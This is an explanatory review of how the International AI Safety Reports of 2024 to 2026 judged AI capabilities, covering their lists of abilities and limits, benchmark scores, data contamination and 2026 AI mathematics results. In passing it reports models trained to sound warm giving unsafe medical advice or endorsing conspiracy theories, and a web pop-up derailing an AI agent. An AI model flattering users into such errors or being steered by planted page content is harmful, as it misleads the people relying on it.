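# What the International AI Safety Reports Said About AI Capabilities and Their Future, 2024 to 2026

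## The reports and how they reach a judgement

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks. Governments started the series in November 2023 at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. Five publications have appeared: an interim report in May 2024, a first full report in January 2025, two shorter "Key Updates" in autumn 2025 and a second full report in February 2026. The interim and full reports cover what the technology can do, what risks it brings and how developers and governments might manage them. The chapters on capabilities are the easiest to compare with later events, because AI has advanced so much since the first ones appeared.

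### Who writes and who reviews

The leaders at Bletchley asked for an evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI, and their joint declaration emphasised risks from the most capable models, those at the "frontier". In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite that wording to explain their focus on what they call emerging risks. The British government publishes the reports, and its AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, share the work of the secretariat.

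The writers come mostly from universities and research organisations. The 2026 edition had a team of more than 30, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers under the Chair. The senior advisers hold very different views on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could escape human control, has served alongside Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it will spread slowly, much as other technologies have.

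Governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Several are officials, including Canada's Chief Science Advisor and a member of the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 list has 29 countries because the United States dropped out, though many of the writers and advisers still work there.

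The reports go through two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they know, and the writers then send a consolidated draft to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The group of reviewers has grown since the interim report, for which the secretariat thanked a handful of British organisations. By January 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 report. The writers consider all the feedback and decide what to use, taking it up "where appropriate".

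Bengio wrote in his forewords to the first two reports that the British government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists, and every full edition carries a statement that the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do the summaries of the UN's climate panel. The writers also make no policy recommendations. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview on the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio discussed international treaties as an AI researcher and not as Chair. The drawback of this arrangement is that a reader cannot take a judgement in the report as the position of, say, China or Hinton, because a disclaimer in each edition separates the text from the views of individual contributors and of the governments behind it.

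### The editions

| Edition | Published | Experts | Writing cut-off, where stated | Place of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | – | Chapter 2, about 16 pages |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 5 December 2024 | Chapter 1, about 32 pages, plus a Chair's note on OpenAI's o3 model |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 18 writers under the Chair, plus panel and advisers | – | The opening section |
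| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Over 100 in the series as a whole | – | Not its subject, which is risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | Evidence published before December 2025 | Chapter 1, about 28 pages, with forecasts and scenarios to 2030 |

A report's cut-off date matters more than its publication date for judging how well its claims have held up. The first full report had a cut-off of 5 December 2024. Within weeks, OpenAI announced o3 test results strong enough that Bengio added a note about them at the front of the otherwise finished report.

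Episodes like that led to the Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the reason in the title of their article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, and the foreword to the first update describes significant changes within months, sometimes weeks. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) gives the dates of both updates. Only the October update adds anything substantial on capabilities.

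No further Key Update or announcement of a third full edition is known as of early October 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), revised on 1 June 2026, still gives the number of updates as two. Each of the three large reports came out shortly before an international AI summit (Seoul, Paris, then India), and the next summit takes place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A third edition in the first half of 2027 would fit the pattern, but that is a guess. The newest evidence in the series is about ten months old and predates every model released in 2026.

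The series is easy to confuse with a newer report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio, the chair of the series, co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The 40-member panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* says to expect a fuller one in 2027. The panel's work is a separate process with a wider subject, and the 2026 Safety Report narrowed its own scope partly to avoid duplicating it. The 2026 report kept capabilities but dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered.

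### How developers make and run a model

Many of the reports' claims about future progress depend on how much computing power developers use at each stage of building and running a model.

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which has many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths vary and are called weights. Developers train the model instead of programming its abilities by hand. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a huge number of repetitions, the network has internal representations of the patterns in its data. The size of a training run is the total number of individual calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). "Compute" means the computing resources used to train or run a model.

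The first and usually largest stage is pre-training. Developers collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and feed the model billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict how a text continues. Bengio and colleagues say pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not especially good at following instructions.

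Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples chosen for a purpose, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward can be based on which answers people prefer, or on an automatic check where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics or in code that either runs or fails. Automatic checks don't require a person to grade each answer, and they have driven much of the progress that the two most recent reports on capabilities describe.

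Inference is the use of the finished model, when someone types a question and the model generates a reply. Longer replies use more compute. Reasoning models are post-trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and their accuracy on hard problems tends to rise when they have more compute for these steps. Developers call this use of extra compute inference-time scaling. It lets a company get better answers without pre-training a larger model, a possibility that people overlooked when they equated progress with ever larger training runs.

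The last step is to combine the model with other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Software that lets a model plan, keep notes and use tools is called scaffolding, and a model with scaffolding and a goal is an AI agent. The same model can do considerably better or worse depending on its scaffolding, so a test score measures the model and its scaffolding together, even when a chart names only the model.

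In practice developers go back and forth between these stages, and outsiders see little of the process. Bengio and colleagues list this among the gaps in the 2026 evidence, noting that the public knows little about how companies build their most advanced models and less about systems that companies use only internally. The capability chapters therefore mostly describe what companies have released or chosen to announce.

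### How the writers word a judgement

Some statements in the reports are measurements with a cited source, so a reader can look up the source and repeat the comparison. For example, in the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state that the best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, up from about 40% in late 2024.

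The 2026 report describes its sources as "scientific, technical, and socioeconomic evidence", which in practice includes journal articles, preprints, surveys, databases of test results and AI developers' own documents. Asterisks in the references mark the many sources that come from AI companies. For instance, the claim that leading models score over 80% on a graduate-level science test rests on the same company reference that is cited for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Excluding such sources would leave little to say about the newest models, but including them means that, on some central questions, an independent panel repeats figures from the companies it is assessing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute and test results, supplied the data for the 2026 report's main chart of scores, and a member of its staff also helped write the report.

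Other judgements summarise opinion. The best-known example is a pair of lists in the 2026 edition, which set out what "Most experts agree" AI can and cannot do. The lists come with no vote, survey or count. "Most experts" appears to mean that the writers, after reading the literature and hearing from their reviewers, believe few specialists would object. They may well be right, given how many specialists took part, but readers could mistake the phrase for a measured result.

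When specialists object, the writers say so. Contributors to the first two reports say they "continue to disagree on several questions", and the interim report ends with a page of differing views. The UN panel, by contrast, required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, Ressa told reporters, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Safety Report's approach shows policymakers where the disagreement lies, but it also lets the writers publish a sentence about the future that covers every outcome.

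The 2026 edition tried, in part, to describe future progress more precisely. Bengio explains in the foreword that the team drew on new work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which gathers predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, and by the OECD, which wrote four scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. Forecasts give dates and numbers, so they can be checked against what happens. But the executive summary still calls it "plausible" that progress by 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at current rates, or accelerates dramatically, without giving a probability for any of these.

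### Four marks for checking a judgement

Four marks are enough to compare the judgements with what had happened by October 2026.

- *Borne out*: later evidence agrees with the judgement.
- *Overtaken*: AI progress passed the judgement sooner than the writers stated or implied.
- *Not borne out*: later evidence went against the judgement, or progress was slower than it implied.
- *Unresolved*: nobody can check it yet, usually because its date lies ahead.

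A statement marked "overtaken" may have been true when it was written. For example, a report might have said in late 2025 that AI could not do a certain task, which a system then did the following summer. The mark records how long the statement stayed useful to someone who relied on it.

Some judgements are too vague to mark as right or wrong. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), states that "some experts think a slowdown of progress is by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. No outcome could prove the whole statement wrong, but either view could turn out to be wrong, so it is sensible to mark them separately.

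Claims without a date pose a different problem, because it is unclear when to judge them. The key findings of January 2025 refer to advances "in the coming months and years", a period that had not ended when the next edition came out and will not have ended by 2028. The next full edition is a workable deadline for these claims, because the writers revised their own judgement there. Such claims in the 2026 edition can only be judged by what has happened so far.

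The baseline can also change between editions. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete coding tasks that would take a person over two hours. Four months later the 2026 edition gave the figure as about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The October figure was for tasks that systems completed half of the time, while the February figure was for tasks that they completed "reliably", a stricter standard that only shorter tasks met, so the lower figure does not mean that AI had got worse. The press release for the February edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, went back to a longer figure, "multiple hours".

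## The lists of what AI could and could not do

The interim report and both full reports each contain a short list of tasks that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI can perform and another of tasks it cannot. The three "can" lists follow, slightly shortened.

| Ability | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Assisting programmers, writing short programs | Assisting programmers, small to medium-sized software tasks | Writing and debugging code for narrow, well-defined tasks |
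| Conversation | Fluent over several turns | Fluent in many languages | Fluent in many languages |
| Maths and science | Textbook problems | Textbook problems up to graduate level | Well-posed, exam-style problems at graduate level |
| Images and video | – | Images hard to tell from photographs | Highly realistic images and short video clips |
| Information and research | – | Finding and summarising information from many sources | Contributing to research, such as literature reviews and data analysis |
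| Mixed media | – | Working with text, video and speech at once | – |

The 2026 report no longer lists the ability to handle text, video and speech together, presumably because nobody doubted any more that AI could do it. The 2025 report described programming tasks by their size, while the 2026 report described them by how clearly someone has specified them, so the newer entry sounds more cautious even though the models had improved a great deal. The phrase "exam-style" also limits the maths entry to questions whose answers somebody already knows.

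The "cannot" lists changed in more interesting ways.

| Limitation | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Useful tasks such as household tasks | Useful tasks such as household work | Useful tasks such as household work |
| False statements | Reliably avoiding them | Consistently avoiding them | Avoiding them "with very high reliability" |
| New ideas | "Developing entirely novel complex ideas" | – | Maths and science problems that need "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" |
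| Long projects | – | Multi-day programming or research projects without help | Multi-day projects without help |
| Languages | – | – | Performing as well as in English in languages with much less digital presence |

No task has moved from the "cannot" list of one edition to the "can" list of the next. The wording of the entry on robots has barely changed. The entry on false statements stayed, but its standard rose from "reliably" to "very high reliability", as would be expected if models were making fewer mistakes and the entry had to be reworded to remain true.

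The January 2025 report dropped the entry on new ideas without giving a reason, and the entry came back a year later in another form. At the time of the 2025 report, experts were arguing about whether models such as OpenAI's o1 reasoned at all. The 2025 chapter describes opinion on this as mixed, so perhaps it was no longer accurate to say that most experts agreed. The 2026 version is easier to check, because people can verify that a problem has been solved but can't be certain that an idea is "entirely novel".

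### What the writers meant by a capability

The interim report explains most carefully why such lists are hard to write. AI researchers have no accepted definition of a "capability" because they never observe one. They observe behaviour, meaning the outputs or actions a system produces in a particular context, such as a given prompt. After watching a system in many contexts, they form an impression of what it can do, and they call that impression a capability.

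The same model can therefore have different capabilities in different contexts. Language models had been in use for some time before people discovered that telling a model to "think step-by-step" improved its answers. Tools, which the interim report calls "affordances", have a similar effect. The January 2025 edition cites a review of 16 techniques that developers apply after pre-training. Most of them took less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and they improved the models about as much as five times more pre-training would have.

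A single verified success shows that a system can do something, but to show that it cannot, a researcher would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that might have worked. Both full reports warn that it is hard to prove the absence of an ability, yet the lists put the two kinds of claim side by side in the same confident wording.

The interim report handled the problem better a few paragraphs further on, where the writers paired each skill with a related weakness:

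- Knowledge goes with inconsistency, because models hold a huge range of facts but contradict themselves.
- Creativity goes with hallucination, the fabrication of facts or sources. Both consist of producing something that was not in the data.
- Common-sense reasoning goes with a weak grasp of causes.
- Formal reasoning goes with trouble over compositionality, which means combining many steps that depend on one another.
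- Forecasting goes with difficulty in forming new concepts. One system matched the combined predictions of expert forecasters, yet models seemed to have little ability to come up with wholly new concepts.
- Simulation goes with a lack of "embodiment". Twenty-five AI characters could run a virtual town, but models could not effectively control a physical robot.

Later editions dropped the pairs, but hallucination, compositionality, new concepts and embodiment all reappear in the 2026 "cannot" list. The claim about compositionality had the strongest theoretical support. Most current models use a neural network design called the Transformer, which has known limits, in principle, on arbitrary reasoning of this kind, although the interim report left open how much they matter in practice. The next edition added measurements from two studies, which found that error rates rose with the number of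 steps even faster than a constant error rate per step would imply. With a constant error rate *p*, a model would get an *n*-step problem right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 36% for 50 steps at a 2% error rate.

### Why a "cannot" is not a forecast

Each "cannot" list describes AI at the time of writing, and the wording includes "currently" or "current". The chapter discusses the future separately, and there the January 2025 report allowed for "extremely rapid" progress within months, so its list can't have been meant to hold for years.

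The lists also lack what a forecast needs. They give no date by which a task will become possible, no probability that it won't, and no count of the experts who agree. The January 2025 chapter covers only publicly available systems.

An official who reads in February that AI cannot do something will naturally plan on that basis until the next edition, so it matters how long the entries lasted. The two oldest had survived every edition, which made such planning look safe.

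### Novel insight

The entry on novel insight was out of date after about three months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample to the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without hesitation", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described AI's autonomous contributions to research mathematics as already significant.

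There were good reasons for doubt before that. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about. The episode fits the 2026 lists, which include literature review among the things AI could do and novel insight among the things it could not. It happened before the edition's writing cut-off.

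The 2026 chapter itself contains some evidence the other way. A page or two after the table, it mentions AI systems that had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human ones. It adds that such advances often depend more on how people build the whole system than on how powerful the newest model is.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions by its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to ten more open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180. OpenAI stated that the model generated the mathematical arguments and that staff helped to prepare the manuscripts. Bloom rated these results above the unit distance counterexample. The proofs came with certificates in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person still has to check that the formal statement in Lean matches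 the original problem. SiliconANGLE noted that none of the ten solutions had been peer reviewed when OpenAI announced them.

One objection is that the model only combined other people's ideas. The key step in one Astra result, on a group theory problem called soficity, drew on papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", and Scientific American attributed it to superhuman patience in piecing ideas together rather than a profound leap.

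Company announcements also leave out the failures, which makes it hard to judge how often this works. Epoch AI and Bloom built a benchmark to measure it. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he thought hardest and most interesting from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), each model gets the same problems and the same budget, and has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The models have an offline collection of mathematics papers but no internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

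Then Epoch AI tried again with bigger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more. Those three solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each. With a little more money, the model had solved problems that it "could not" solve under the benchmark's rules, which is the difficulty the interim report had described. Astra made no progress in 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and Epoch AI called such AI breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

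That was on 1 September. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in that release. The jump from two to 17 shows how quickly a low score can go out of date, but it does not measure progress over two months, because OpenAI used a different model and its own procedure.

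OpenAI had given its model roughly 4,000 problems, and it estimates that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. By the company's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The most striking claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts every "nontrivial" zero on the line where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region beside the edges of the strip around that line. The model's 199-page paper rules out all zeros with real part above 7/8, which would mean that the number of primes below *x* differs from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

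The results with the strongest verification from outside OpenAI are the five problems that Astra solved for Epoch AI. The formal statements of those problems existed before the model started. Some came from Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures, and Bloom reviewed the rest. An independent program called Comparator then accepted a proof only if it proved the identical statement.

The results in OpenAI's October release are less well supported. About 42% of the main results come with a full Lean proof, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The zeta result looks like one of the safer ones, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, and someone outside the company has repeated the check. An advisory group of mathematicians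 that OpenAI consulted about how to publish has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Results can also depend on one another. The proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions (a version of Hilbert's tenth problem) relies on two other new, unconfirmed papers from the same release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also undermined two others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*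 (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also says OpenAI should publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Even allowing for all of this, the entry is *overtaken* for mathematics. A 199-page argument that passes a computer check clearly involves heavy compositional reasoning. "Novel insight" is more arguable. The zeta proof uses a new sieve but, by its own description, makes two existing methods compatible, so a sceptic could again call it assembly. Much human mathematics is assembly too, though, and a problem that resisted specialists for decades seems as clear a case as any of one that requires insight. The number theorist Frank Calegari called this a result that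 "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the full Riemann hypothesis.

The verdict also does not depend on a secret model. OpenAI had described Astra as its "next major model", and Astra solved problems that Bloom had chosen because human solutions to them would deserve publication in a high-level journal.

The entry also mentions science, which outside mathematics should be marked *unresolved* because the evidence is much thinner. Biologists and chemists have no equivalent of Lean for checking claims, so they have to run experiments.

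The "can" entry on research is also out of date, at least in mathematics, where AI now contributes more than literature reviews and data analysis. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging some use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### False statements and long projects

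OpenAI's October release supports the claim about false statements. The papers came from a model stronger than the public ones and covered results the company had selected, yet OpenAI almost immediately had to withdraw three because of a sign error and revise 14 others, 2.4% of the manuscripts in total. The true error rate could be lower, because some of the revisions only clarified a hypothesis or updated a citation, or higher, because more than half of the main results have no Lean proof that would expose a mistake. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs of this kind are normal in frontier mathematics, but the sign error was still a false statement.

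Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) gives an example of the problem. A mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release, and the chatbot described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Either the newer model had written up a false proof or the chatbot had dismissed a sound one, so one of the two had stated something false with great confidence, and the mathematician could not easily tell which.

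The 2026 report never puts a number on "very high reliability", but its discussion of medicine and finance suggests the phrase means that people could use the output in high-stakes work without checking it. By that standard the entry is *borne out*, as were its two predecessors. A lower error rate alone wouldn't do much to change this verdict. The rate depends heavily on what people ask, whether the model can search for sources and whether it may decline to answer, so a model could do very well on one set of questions and remain unsafe to trust on another.

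Whether AI can complete multi-day projects is *unresolved* on this evidence. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its unreleased model worked for about 88 hours on a claimed solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But running time doesn't show how much human work a system can replace, and two mathematicians allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

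### Housework

All three International AI Safety Reports listed household robotics among the things AI could not do, but their reasons changed. In the 2024 report, the main obstacle was data. A language model can learn from the internet, whereas a robot learns movement mostly from recordings of robots moving, which are slow and expensive to collect.

The January 2025 edition described three ways around the shortage of data. Researchers could train a model on a large set of captioned videos and then on a smaller set with robot commands, or have an existing model turn videos of people into action plans. They could also train a model on video alone and let it work out the actions, so that it could adapt quickly to a new robot. The edition predicted that such methods would "soon" relieve the shortage.

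The February 2026 International AI Safety Report described models that combine vision, language and action, such as π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics. Given a command like "clean the kitchen", these models could carry out a series of physical steps in a controlled setting they hadn't seen before. They still did badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events.

The 2024 and 2025 entries were therefore *borne out* by the time of the next edition. The 2026 entry is *unresolved*, because its evidence dates from 2025 and its accuracy depends on what counts as "useful". A video of a robot folding a shirt is not enough to show usefulness. A proper test would put robots in ordinary homes they had never been in and record how many chores they finished, what they broke and how often a remote operator had to take over. Progress in mathematics does not help predict the result, because a proof checker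 gives a model quick, free feedback that household chores do not.

### Languages

The 2026 list of limitations adds an entry on languages, which seems slightly at odds with the claim that AI converses fluently in many of them. Both can be true because the entry compares performance in other languages with performance in English. The limitation will remain until that gap closes, however good the models become in Amharic or Quechua.

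The 2026 edition cites an evaluation across 83 languages that found much lower performance in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. Another study found that models reason more effectively in languages with plentiful data, which could widen the gap as reasoning becomes more important. The edition also cites a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models answered 79% of questions about the United States correctly and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

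The cultural figures are dramatic, but they measure knowledge of a culture, which is slightly different from the language ability the entry describes. A model could write perfect Amharic and know little about Ethiopian daily life, or know a lot about it from English sources. The 83-language evaluation matches the entry more closely. The report also notes that most benchmarks are in English, so developers see weak results in other languages less often and have less reason to work on them.

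This entry too is *unresolved*, since all of that evidence predates the models of 2026. A better reasoning method does not by itself remove the identified cause, which is training data that comes mostly from Western sources. Checking the entry would require running the same questions, professionally translated, through a 2026 model in English and a few dozen smaller languages, and comparing the scores.

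## Test scores and the gap between tests and real work

Much of the evidence for the abilities listed in the reports comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to compare models. Each new edition reported higher scores and warned readers not to take them at face value. In 2024 the warning filled a few paragraphs. By February 2026 the problem had a name, the "evaluation gap", and the report called it "a central challenge".

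### Five tests and their scores

The table gives the best score that each edition's text reports on each of five well-known tests. A dash means the text gives no score, though some of the missing scores appear in charts.

| Test | What it asks | May 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions at undergraduate level, in subjects from chemistry to law | – | Above 92% | – | Over 90% |
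| GPQA | Multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry for people with doctoral training | – | 70% | – | Over 80% |
| MATH | Maths problems, from school exercises to international competition level | 84.3% | 94.8% | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | – | 45% | Over 60% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Over 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects | – | – | About 26% | – |

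A model's score on MATH can depend heavily on how people use the model. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that GPT-4 seemed to reach 42.5%, and that later work raised the best result to 84.3%, close to the score of expert human testers. Researchers got the higher score from the same model by letting it write and run code and use that code to check its answers. The first score was therefore only about half of what GPT-4 could reach. By January 2025, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had scored 94.8% on MATH, up from about 5% for AI in 2021.

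Scores that high leave a test little room to measure further progress. The first full report gives the MMLU score as "above 92%" and the second as "over 90%", which is a looser description of a score that had stopped changing much, not a decline. Some of the remaining errors may come from the test itself, since benchmarks can contain questions whose official answers are wrong.

GPQA remained a useful test for longer. People without doctoral-level knowledge of the subject can't answer its questions reliably, even with internet access. On its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and a preview version of o1 reached 70% that September, as high as people with doctorates in each question's field. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance alone can move a score of 80% by five or six points in either direction,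 and a small lead over another model is weak evidence that one is better.

Humanity's Last Exam was created because tests like these were becoming too easy for AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the best models answered about 26% of its questions correctly in August 2025, while models from early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly.

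The reports' conclusions became stronger as the scores rose. The 2024 report described models as approaching human level on many benchmarks. The 2026 report placed them "at or above the level of human experts" on standardised evaluations in a growing range of well-defined subjects. The words "standardised" and "well-defined" are important, because the same chapter explains at length why such scores don't carry over to ordinary work.

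### What can go wrong with a score

Models learn from a large part of the internet, which includes benchmark questions and their answers. Developers have sometimes accidentally trained models on these answers, a problem called data contamination, and the models then scored well without having the ability being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not track or disclose contamination, so outsiders can rarely tell how much it raised a particular score.

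Memorisation can also lead models to wrong answers when no exact question has leaked. In one example Bengio gives, researchers asked language models to complete a common phrase with a new ending. Larger models were more likely to get this wrong because they reproduced the familiar ending. A study Bengio and colleagues cite in the October update found that reasoning models' performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased benchmark questions.

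The January 2025 edition notes that the same model can both memorise and reason, and that some systems had done well on problems whose solutions were not in their training data, including International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Contamination therefore raises scores by an unknown amount, but the scores may still reflect real ability.

Other problems come from the questions themselves. Multiple-choice tests let a model find the right option by a shortcut. Maths benchmarks mostly use problems that have a clear answer and an established method, whereas a working mathematician often has incomplete information and several reasonable approaches. A benchmark can also miss behaviour that matters to users. In one experiment described in the 2026 edition, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as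 giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, even though their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Comparisons between AI and human performance are less reliable than they look. Bengio notes that "human performance" on ImageNet, an influential test of image recognition, was based on labels chosen by a single graduate student. The human baseline for MATH has a similar weakness. The interim report refers to "expert human testers", but the January 2025 edition describes a single gold medallist from the Mathematical Olympiad, who sets a demanding standard but doesn't represent mathematicians in general.

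Some of these faults make AI look less capable than it is. The October update cites *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong*, an analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. If that is correct, a model would lose points for answering those questions correctly. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions or no tools, as the GPT-4 results on MATH show. The evaluation gap is therefore an error of unknown size in either direction, though the reports mostly discuss scores that are too high.

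### Jagged performance

Bengio and colleagues call AI abilities "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at one that seems easier. Systems that solved olympiad problems still miscounted the objects in a picture and struggled to reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks. One website pop-up could derail an AI agent's entire task. Irrelevant information in a maths problem also lowered accuracy, by 17.5% for a preview version of o1, according to a study cited in the January 2025 edition.

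In the interim report, Bengio had already described this idea as "uneven performance". For example, a model that has learned the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" will not automatically be able to say who the ninth Chancellor was. Training on such sentences teaches the model to go from the name to the office, but may not teach it the reverse. People who know the fact in one direction nearly always know it in the other.

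Jaggedness is the main reason a test that works for people can fail for AI. A law exam covers a small part of a lawyer's job, but employers accept it because a person who passes can also read a calendar, notice a missing page and ask when something is unclear. They can't assume that an AI that passes can do any of these things, so somebody has to separately check whether it can do the rest of the job.

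AI systems have scored much lower on tests closer to office work. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues cite a customer service simulation in which the best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. Experts had judged the simulation realistic in 90% of cases. In a simulated small software company, the best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks such as gathering information and writing emails. On open-ended web tasks like planning a trip or making a purchase, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

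These results fit the idea of an evaluation gap, but they are also benchmark scores, so they show only that AI did worse on harder and messier tests in 2025. Developers can raise scores on a simulated office just as they did on GPQA, and a high score there would still not show how well the system does in a real office.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified seemed to avoid many of these problems because its tasks come from real programming work. Each task is a problem that somebody reported in an open-source Python project. The model gets the project's code and the report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It isn't shown the tests that decide the result. Some of these tests failed before the original repair and must now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, so that a fix doesn't break something else. The score is the share of problems for which every test passes.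 "Verified" refers to a set of 500 problems that OpenAI had programmers screen in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

Scores rose from almost nothing at the beginning of 2024 to over 60%. The January 2025 edition gave 45% for August 2024, but the October update gave a lower figure, about 40%, for late that year. The two figures probably come from different collections of results, in which the testers gave the models different scaffolding.

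By then, an analysis cited by Bengio and colleagues had found up to 35% verbatim overlap between the models' text and the benchmark's problems, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test designed to limit contamination, the top reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without external tools. The tests also check only whether code works. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an AI agent's working code still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

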